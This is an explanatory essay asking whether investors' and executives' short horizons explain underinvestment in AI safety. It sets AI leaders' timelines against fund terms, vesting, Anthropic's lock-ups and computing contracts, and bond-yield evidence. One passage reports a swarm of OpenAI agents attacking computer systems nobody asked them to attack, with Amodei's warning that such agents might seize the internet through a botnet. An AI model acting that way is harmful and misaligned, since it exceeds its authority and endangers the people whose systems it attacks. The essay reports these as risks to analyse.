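# Short AI timelines and the claim that short-termism explains underinvestment in AI safety

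## The horizon mismatch argument and what it assumes

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable systems fund much of this work, and many researchers think they spend too little on it. One explanation is that the worst harms are too far off to concern today's investors and executives, who will have sold their shares or left by the time the harms arrive. This explanation comes from an older debate about companies and climate change. It depends on the harms being distant, because if they come soon, the same investors and executives will still be there.

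The technology at issue is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers instead use the narrower term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A company might build AGI some time before the economy changed much. A person's *timeline* is their forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, properly stated as a probability distribution. Someone with a short timeline puts a large share of the probability on the next few years, but need not be certain.

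*Underinvestment in safety* means devoting less money or talent to preventing harm, or accepting less delay for it, than would be best for everyone affected. Delay counts because a company that holds a product back for another month of testing loses sales, even though the loss doesn't appear in any safety budget.

A decision-maker's *horizon* is the period over which their own payoff depends on the company's results. Write H for the date on which it ends. The horizon mismatch argument then runs:

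1. The harm arrives after H.
2. Those who decide weigh only what happens before H.
3. Preventing the harm costs money now.
4. So they underinvest in preventing it.

The argument is better read as a claim about degree, in which the weight a company gives to outcomes drops steeply after H and its spending on prevention drops too. Taken strictly, the premises imply that a company that gives no weight to anything after H, and expects the harm only after H, should spend nothing on preventing it. AI companies do spend something, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, lists twelve developers that have published frameworks for managing severe risks.

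The argument also assumes, though the four lines do not state it, that the price an investor gets for selling at H does not reflect harm that comes later. If buyers foresaw a disaster and cared about it, they would pay less for the shares, so the investor would have reason to care about it too. The price could fail to reflect the harm because buyers do not foresee it, or because they too expect to sell in time.

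### Where the horizons come from

A venture fund is a pool of money that pension funds, endowments and wealthy families commit to a management firm for a fixed term. The managers buy stakes in young companies, try to sell them before the term ends, and return the proceeds to the investors after keeping a share of the profit. Once the fund has sold a stake and paid out, later events at the company don't change what the managers or investors earned from it, so the fund's term sets a horizon.

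Start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, and a vesting schedule sets when the staff own them. An engineer who leaves early forfeits any unvested shares. The vesting date is the earliest the engineer's horizon can end, because someone who owns shares but cannot sell them is as exposed to the company's fortunes as before. In a private company, staff may be unable to sell until the company arranges a sale or lists on the stock market. After a listing, a *lock-up*, a period during which existing holders may not sell, can delay a sale further.

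An executive's salary and bonus end with their tenure, and they mostly escape blame for a later accident because a successor will have to explain it. Founders who control their companies don't fit this pattern well. They may stay for decades with most of their wealth in the firm, so H may be much later for them.

### Carney's tragedy of the horizon

The argument is best known from *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech on climate change that Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave at the insurance market Lloyd's of London in September 2015. Carney asked why so little was being done when the science was clear, and answered that the catastrophic effects would come "beyond the traditional horizons of most actors". He put the horizon at about two years for monetary policy, about a decade for financial stability policy, which extends to the edge of the credit cycle, and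 typically three years for credit ratings. Companies think within the business cycle and politicians within the political one. The worst damage from global warming comes after all of these, so it falls on future generations, and the present one has no direct incentive to prevent it.

Carney contrasted this with the tragedy of the commons, the standard problem of environmental economics. Herders share a pasture, and each gains the whole value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so together they ruin it. The harm doesn't have to be distant, since the herders may go hungry the same winter. Economists' remedies are property rights and limits on supply. A horizon problem requires some way to make distant losses count today, and Carney proposed several. Companies would disclose their emissions and their plans for cutting them, governments would publish a range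 of likely future carbon prices, and firms would run stress tests, which he said could act as a "time machine".

The contrast is not entirely clear, because a cost to future generations both comes later and falls on other people, and Carney's phrase doesn't separate the two. In *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), the law professor Mark Roe treats climate change as a commons problem, in which companies impose costs on others, whenever those costs arrive.

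Carney's audience of insurers is a test case for the argument because they were already paying for storms and floods. Their inflation-adjusted losses from weather had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion a year in the decade before the speech. He found them among the most determined advocates of early action, as the argument predicts when a harm moves inside the horizon. But insurers sell short policies, and they can also protect themselves by raising prices or withdrawing cover. In extreme cases in the Caribbean, Carney said, householders could no longer get private insurance, mortgage lending dried up and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. The nearness of the harm made insurers careful about their own losses, but they could limit those without preventing losses to others.

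The speech also argues that early emissions cuts cost less than late ones, because warming depends on cumulative emissions, and that by the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability "it may already be too late". People can therefore fail to prevent a danger even when it falls within everyone's horizon, because prevention takes longer than the time left. If research on controlling very capable AI systems took ten years, a harm five years away would be near enough to frighten investors, but new research would not be finished in time to stop it.

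In *A New Horizon*, Carney (2019) repeated the diagnosis and said that banks, investors and financial policymakers had short horizons. Ten years after the original speech, Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in financial markets, concluded that disclosure had not been enough. Emissions were still rising, and in its view market incentives remained too short-term. This conclusion fits the horizon argument, but it fits Roe's reading equally well, because even investors with perfect information about a cost have little reason to act on it if others will pay.

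### The argument applied to AI companies

Writers on AI risk have used the same reasoning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an early version, in which businesses under intense competition focus much more on short-term gains than on long-term outcomes, and so pursue quick profits even if doing so endangers society later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that market actors may systematically underinvest in reducing a risk when there is a long delay between an action and its consequences. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a company must weigh a definite cost today against a benefit that nobody can estimate. The support for this is thin, since the report relies on economic theory, describes the empirical evidence as scarce, and cites a 2012 paper on short-termism and the financial crisis for the point about delay. The *International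 AI Safety Report 2026* mentions delay only in a list, saying that companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace".

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies the argument more fully. Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI systems and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the question, although his employer did not fund the research. He starts from John Downer's *Rational Accidents*, a 2024 book on catastrophic technologies. Downer observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and that corporate strategy must satisfy investors and support quarterly earnings, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

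Trout then separates AI companies' work on frequent small failures from their work on catastrophic ones. Small failures get attention because customers notice them, and a firm that stopped its chatbots from inventing facts would win business. Work on catastrophic failures doesn't reliably bring that advantage. "Temporality compounds the problem", he writes, because a start-up under pressure to multiply its revenue has trouble waiting for the benefits, even though this work might well serve its long-term interest.

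He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team it had formed to study the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is evidence of neglect, which supports the conclusion of the horizon mismatch argument, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored a harm because of when it would occur.

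Downer's observation concerns rare accidents, which need not be far off. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of disaster every year. A manager who stays for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before one happens. This seems to affect the manager's incentives much as a harm beyond H would, but new information about timing would not change it. Shorter AI timelines bring a late harm closer, but they do not by themselves make an improbable harm likely.

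### Three meanings of short-termism

*Short-termism* means giving later gains and losses less weight than the owners' long-run interest warrants. People use the word for at least three failings, and shorter AI timelines affect them very differently.

The failing Carney described is a horizon, H, that ends too early. The decision-maker counts losses before H in full and ignores any after it. If H is eight years away, a harm that moves from year twelve to year four goes from no weight to full weight. If the harm's date is a probability distribution instead of a single year, the change is smoother but still large. Raising the chance that the harm arrives before H from 20% to 60% triples its weight. But AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and the harm may come earlier, from weaker systems, or some years later. A short timeline moves the harm inside the horizon only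 if the two dates are close together.

Roe defines stock market short-termism as markets over-emphasising immediate results and discounting long-term results too heavily. At a discount rate *r*, a loss of one dollar in *t* years counts today as 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars. Suppose the owners' interest warrants a rate of 5% and the company uses 15%. A loss twenty years away then gets about 16% of the weight it should have, and a loss three years away gets about 76%. A closer date therefore makes the error much smaller but does not remove it, because the rate is still too high.

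Managers are also under pressure to show good results each quarter. Shareholders who cannot judge the worth of a company's research will judge the company by its reported earnings, so a manager who wants to please them gains by cutting anything whose cost shows up now and whose benefit does not. Safety work is an easy target because its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, which does not appear in an earnings report. Even if the harm is three years away instead of thirty, the company will still report earnings about a dozen times before it occurs.

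Private companies don't have to publish quarterly reports, but funding rounds put similar pressure on them. According to Trout, a start-up that fails to grow as promised can stall and lose its backers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes companies that may sincerely intend to put safety first but still face shareholder pressure to cut corners. Shorter AI timelines do little to reduce this pressure unless investors themselves start asking about the danger.

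The three failings often occur together. Downer's remark about managers combines a horizon that ends too early (posts that last a few years) with quarterly pressure. A reader who accepts all of it could easily assume that a closer date would relieve both.

### When the harm is close

People with short timelines deny that the harm arrives after H. They think transformative AI and its worst dangers may come while today's funds still hold their shares and today's executives are still in their jobs, though whether the forecasts fall within those periods depends on the contracts. If they are right, the horizon mismatch argument fails to show that companies will underinvest in safety, but companies may still underinvest for other reasons.

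A closer date would fix underinvestment only if decision-makers stood to lose enough from a harm within their planning horizon to make prevention worthwhile for them. One reason to doubt this is *externality*, harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit. The *International AI Safety Report* compares many potential harms from AI with pollution and tobacco in this respect. Short-termism is a failure to serve the owners' long-run interest, while underinvestment is a failure to serve everyone affected, so a company could plan a century ahead for its shareholders and still underinvest. *Limited liability*, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, widens the gap between the owners' interest and everyone else's. A fund with $100 million in an AI company can lose at most $100 million, whether the company causes a billion dollars of damage or a trillion.

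The other main candidate explanation is *race dynamics*, the incentives to cut safety or move faster that arise because a rival may get there first. A company may expect the harm soon and expect to suffer from it, yet continue because it believes that holding back would only give someone else the lead. Economists are still working out when competition has this effect. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, reports a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on whether AI developers put speed or safety first.

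Even if every investor and executive at an AI company expected to be there when the harm came, they might still spend too little to prevent it, because some of the harm would fall on others and because they feared rivals.

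## Expected dates set against fund lives, vesting periods and tenures

Most heads of large AI companies who give a date expect something close to transformative AI by 2029. A typical venture fund, share grant or executive post that began in 2026 will still be running then. If the forecasts are right, the first premise of the horizon mismatch argument, that the harm arrives after H, is false for most of the people it describes. Anthropic is a partial exception because it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and many of its staff and early backers can sell shares before the dangers its chief executive has warned about arrive.

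### What the heads of AI companies expect

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a summit in India in February 2026 that the company might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though an "early version" could be almost anything. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. In December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, which is a bigger claim but harder to check against a date.

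OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it is making strong progress. It means a system that can advance AI research, including research on keeping AI under control, while people supervise it. An earlier target was an automated "research intern" by September 2026, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has met that target by its own measurements, though people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An automated researcher would fall short of transformative AI, but could bring it closer by speeding up the research. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI can move staff and computers to meet it.

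Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a system more skilled than the most capable humans, which could prove unsolved theorems, operate a computer as a remote worker would, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects such AI to take a while to spread through society, which is why he predicts that it will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Transformative AI requires a changed economy, so on his view it could come some years after powerful AI.

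Amodei's nearest date comes from a warning about what AI might be able to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027. For the damage to happen, the agents would also have to behave as badly as the ones in the incident.

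Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has shortened his AGI forecast considerably in less than a year. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he repeated that range at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. By May he was saying 2030, give or take a year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected it within two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029.

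The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) explains that he requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that as a test he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. At Davos he had also required physical skills, so a slightly looser definition may account for part of the change. At a summit in Dublin in the autumn, he reportedly warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

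Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a July 2025 letter that superintelligence was in sight, but he gave no year.

### How long investors, staff and executives stay

A venture fund usually lasts ten years, and its managers can often extend it by a year or two if their investors agree. A fund that started in 2021 would end between 2031 and 2033, and one that started at the end of 2026 would end between 2036 and 2038. Both would still be open on all of the dates above.

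Managers rarely hold a stake for a fund's whole life, because they spend the first few years choosing companies and have to sell before the end. Holding periods can vary widely even among investors in the same company. According to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, Anthropic's first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, while those who bought in early summer 2026 paid $58.90. Most holders will be free to sell by mid-May 2027. By then the first investors will have waited about six years, while some of the 2026 buyers could sell after about one.

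Staff typically earn their shares over four years, and often none vest until the end of the first year. An engineer who joined an AI company at the end of 2026 would finish vesting at the end of 2030, at least a year after Hassabis expects AGI. One who joined in 2023 will finish in 2027, although companies often make further grants to people they want to keep.

The median tenure of S&P 500 chief executives was 4.8 years in 2022, according to the data firm Equilar. A chief executive appointed at the end of 2026 who stayed that long would leave in the autumn of 2031. The heads of the AI companies are not typical, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all already held their posts for longer than that.

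In December 2025, Hassabis forecast that AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By then, shares granted that month would have vested, and a chief executive appointed that month would, at the median, have just left. Only the investors in a new fund would still have been in place. Ten months later, he had moved his forecast to within all three periods. A forecast that can move this far in less than a year may not persuade many people to change their plans, even if they respect the forecaster.

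### Anthropic's lock-ups

American lock-ups usually last 180 days. Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a law firm's template for companies preparing to list, applies that period to directors, executives and nearly all other holders. Anthropic's lock-up lasts at most 180 days for most existing holders and at most 365 days for its seven co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. The Tech Portal reports that holders can still sell about 3.6 billion shares before those limits are reached.

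When trading began on 19 November 2026, staff and executives other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings, or about 315 million shares. Further releases follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. By then, the schedule in *Anthropic Aktie* will have freed about 1.6 billion shares for sale, compared with the 980 million sold in the offering. Up to 1.7 billion more follow shortly after the annual results, and about 3 billion after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May, whichever comes first.

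Staff can therefore sell a large part of their shares before March 2027, when the period in Amodei's warning begins. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they can sell another 35% once the company publishes its first quarterly results. If those results come early in the year, an employee could have sold 45% before the earliest date Amodei gave for the danger. The founders have to wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says they may sell up to 29% of their shares from May, or slightly earlier if the first-quarter results are out, and the rest only after the third-quarter results or a year after the prospectus. They will still own most of their shares when the warning period ends.

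However, the end of a lock-up only allows people to sell, and their time horizon lasts until they actually sell. Someone who sells 45% of their shares still has the other 55% at risk. Many will keep more than that because they expect the price to rise.

Staff also can't sell quickly in response to bad news, such as an alarming test result. After their first two opportunities to sell, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. The wait gives staff some reason to care about harms in the next month or two, but little reason to care about later ones.

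A private company can let its staff cash out before it lists. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Vesting schedules and listing dates are therefore an imperfect guide to when staff at private companies can cash out.

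The horizon argument also assumes that the people who decide are the people with money at stake. At Anthropic these groups only partly overlap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote and no claim on profits. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. These trustees have no financial horizon, since their own payoff never depended on the company's results. They might still neglect a distant danger for reasons unrelated to the share price.

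In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trust changes much for now. He concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the people with the most power at Anthropic may stay for decades, while the people who do much of the safety work can sell their shares within months.

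### Contracts that outlast the shareholders

Anthropic's obligations run much further into the future than its lock-ups. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on computing power from Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. A similar contract with Google, for at least $111.1 billion, runs to July 2033, and one with Microsoft, for $31.4 billion, runs to May 2033, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Hindustan Times (2026) mentions a 20-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to make some payments between 2031 and 2045.

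The Tech Portal reports that the total had reached about $895.4 billion by November 2026. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, leaving more than nine-tenths due later. An earlier draft of the prospectus described part of the spending as cancellable at 90 days' notice, so not all of it is equally firm.

A company's contract with Amazon to 2036 doesn't make its engineers plan that far ahead. Once an engineer has sold her shares, she owes Amazon nothing, and the buyers bear the loss if the company cannot pay. The contract can affect her only if buyers foresee trouble in the 2030s and pay less for her shares.

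The contract lengthens Amazon's horizon. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic owes it money for another decade, so Amazon would lose heavily if Anthropic collapsed in the early 2030s. But Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and it has no board seat. It may have influence as a supplier, but it has no formal say in how much Anthropic spends on safety.

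These contracts may also make delay more expensive. If Anthropic held back a model for six months of testing, it would lose the revenue and still have to pay for the computers. Using the computers for other work might reduce the loss. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power its researchers used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI calculates that extra work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

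### If the slower forecasts are right

Some forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' median estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2100 was 80%. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their median without the assumption would be later.

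The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Hassabis's standard is at least as high, so different definitions cannot explain a gap of about twenty years.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, falls between the two. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he agrees with the forecast Hassabis gave at Davos, which Marcus reads as 2031 to 2036, and says there will be no AGI this decade.

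The table lists the forecasts and horizons by date. Horizons that need a starting date run from the end of 2026.

| Date | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Anthropic staff other than the founders can sell 10% of their shares | Horizon |
| End of 2026 to end of 2027 | AI smarter than any human (Musk) | Forecast |
| January 2027 to January 2028, or much later | Powerful AI (Amodei) | Forecast |
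| March to September 2027 | AI agents may be able to take over the internet (Amodei) | Warning |
| By 17 May 2027 | 180-day limit on Anthropic's lock-ups | Horizon |
| By mid-November 2027 | 365-day limit for its founders and large holders | Horizon |
| About February 2028 | Early superintelligence (Altman) | Forecast |
| March 2028 | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Target |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | AGI (Hassabis) | Forecast |
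| End of 2030 | A new four-year share grant finishes vesting | Horizon |
| Autumn 2031 | A new chief executive leaves, at the median | Horizon |
| 2031 to 2036 | AGI (Hassabis in January 2026, endorsed by Marcus) | Forecast |
| April 2036 | Anthropic's contract with Amazon ends | Contract |
| End of 2036 to end of 2038 | A new venture fund closes | Horizon |
| 2045 | Last of Anthropic's expected payments for computing | Contract |
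| 2050 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute experts) | Forecast |

If AGI arrives in 2050, every fund now open will have closed, today's share grants will have vested long before, and Anthropic's last payments will have been made five years earlier. A founder who kept control for life might still be in charge, but hardly anyone else in the table would be. The first premise of the horizon mismatch argument would then be true of any harm that requires AGI. But 2050 is only a median, and even the panel's experts presumably leave some chance of AGI within the life of a new fund.

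If Marcus is right and AGI arrives in 2033, a new equity grant would already have vested and the median new chief executive would have left, but a fund that started in 2026 could still own its shares. The short-termism argument would then apply to staff and managers, and much less to their investors.

Some of the nearer dangers also don't depend on AGI arriving soon. The swarm Amodei described would not need to match people at every intellectual task, and neither would whatever caused the security incident Hassabis expects. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and still think a very costly attack by AI agents is likely before 2030.

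### What leaders say and what they plan on

A forecast can change a company's behaviour only if the company's leaders believe it. Their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe, because they have other reasons to name an early date. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. When an interviewer at Davos asked him about Altman's view of AGI, he replied that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

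Journalists can also make a forecast sound firmer than it was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to Amodei a "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses in a data centre within a year or two. In the essay itself, he had said it might take considerably longer.

Amodei's record suggests that his forecasts are more than salesmanship. In early 2025 he said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, and Fortune judges that this largely came true at Anthropic. Fortune also considers him largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities, but less reliable about their effects on the world.

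Better evidence comes from plans that would hurt a company if its expected date were wrong. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, reports that OpenAI has made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and combined several lines of research around it. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Both companies seem to be organising themselves around rapid progress as well as talking about it.

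Anthropic's computing contracts fit that picture, but they don't show when it expects powerful AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Nobody would sign them without expecting a great deal of growth. But a company would want the computers whether it expected powerful AI in 2027, which it would then need to run, or steadier progress and a growing number of customers.

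Signing a contract to 2036 suggests that Anthropic's leaders expect the company to exist in 2036. They may believe that powerful AI is a year or two away and that they will probably get through its arrival without ruin. In that case, their early date for the technology would not imply an early date for the harm, which is what the horizon argument is about.

Amodei's share sale is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Two months after his warning, he sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million. A chief executive who feared a disaster in 2027 might do that, but so might one who had most of his wealth in a single company and wanted to diversify.

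## Whether investors share the short timelines

The heads of AI companies may expect transformative AI within a few years, but they are building it largely with investors' money. An investor who doubts their forecasts still thinks any harm from it will come after H, so has no new reason to pay for safety. Investors don't have to publish their own forecasts, so economists have tried to infer them from the prices investors pay, especially for government bonds.

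### How interest rates could reveal expectations

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either abundance or extinction should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then, and someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save at all. In either case people save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract lenders.

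The relation, a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule, is:

real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is a plain preference for having things sooner. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When this measure equals 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

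If impatience is 1%, the chance of extinction is zero and aversion is 1, an economy growing by 2% a year has a real rate of 1% + 0% + (1 × 2%), or 3%. Chow and colleagues define the benign kind of transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the real rate is 1% + 0% + (1 × 30%), or 31%. Growth of 2% with a 28% chance of extinction each year would also give 31%, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether people expect rapid growth or a high risk of extinction.

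Uncertainty about the future makes these figures much lower. Outcomes in which people are very rich add little to a bond's price, because its payment would be worth little to them. At a real yield of 3%, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years costs about $74. If buyers see an even chance that by then they will be dead or too rich to care about $100, they will pay half as much, and the yield rises to about 10.4%. If they put the chance at one in ten, the yield rises only to about 4.1%.

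Some evidence supports the link between growth and real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields preceded faster growth over the next ten years or more, although the periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together. Chow and colleagues find similar results across 89 countries, using inflation forecasts to calculate real rates.

The evidence on extinction is much thinner, because nobody has a record of how the risk has changed over time. In the 2023 post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals who learn they will live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people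 plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that bond prices would reflect a danger to everyone.

### Bond yields in 2026

The best measure of the long-term real interest rate is the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, called TIPS in the United States. At the end of 2022, the 30-year TIPS yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less, unless bond prices were badly wrong.

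Real yields have since risen considerably. On 23 November 2026 they were 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Four days earlier, ten-year bonds had sold at auction at a yield of 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) describes as the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

Yields would rise like this if investors were starting to expect short timelines, but there are more ordinary explanations. *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) traces the rise back to the end of 2021, when the 30-year real yield was −0.6% because the US Federal Reserve had bought so many of the bonds. The yield rose sharply as the Fed wound down its purchases, and Richter attributes the continuing rise in long-term yields to inflation and government debt. In November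 2026 the ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days, which another *US-Anleihen* report puts down to investors expecting a stricter Fed. The yield was higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, when hardly anyone was expecting transformative AI.

AI could also raise rates because companies need so much capital to build it. Federal Reserve policymakers have debated AI's effect on rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note, and a Reuters columnist suggests bond investors may be responding to the latest AI spending plans. But companies would borrow to build data centres if they expected good profits, even if they did not expect 30% growth or extinction.

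If AI explained all of the past year's rise in the ten-year yield, about one percentage point, the calculation above would imply about a one-in-ten chance of extinction or extreme wealth within ten years. The five-year yield is harder to reconcile with the dates that AI companies' leaders give, because a one-in-ten chance within five years should add about two percentage points to it, yet it is lower than the yields on longer bonds. An investor could still expect AGI by 2029 and think, as Amodei does, that the economy will take longer to change. That belief would have little effect on a five-year bond.

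### How yields moved when companies released new models

The level of yields depends on many things besides AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore looks at how yields changed around major AI model releases. The original study covered 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

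They follow yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, starting early because some outsiders try a model before the public does. They use a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases, because more than half the releases came in 2025 and many of these periods overlap. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeat the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

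Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If releases had no effect, a movement this large within 15 trading days before or after a release would occur about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With the full 30 days the figure is 13%, so the evidence is weaker over the longer period.

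Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier. Around the other 13, when the forecast date moved later, yields did not change significantly. The pattern remains if any one release date is left out, so it does not depend on GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

Yields fell, but the formula predicts that they would have risen if good news about AI had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. In a simple model like the one above, the fall implies that an average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, those effects would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge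 that these amounts may seem surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible.

A change in the odds of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its odds should move both prices in the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones.

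Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moved the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. That seems reasonable, but a reaction to news doesn't show when investors expect transformative AI, and a fall in yields doesn't indicate that they became more afraid of extinction. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, likewise finds no consistent evidence that AI developments have raised rates.

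The response of bond yields to a model's release may also depend on who can use the model. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run.

### Why low yields might be misleading

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, argues that transformative AI could lower interest rates even as it sharply raised growth. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go mostly to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who depend on wages may expect to become poorer, so they save more and buy safe bonds, which pushes yields down.

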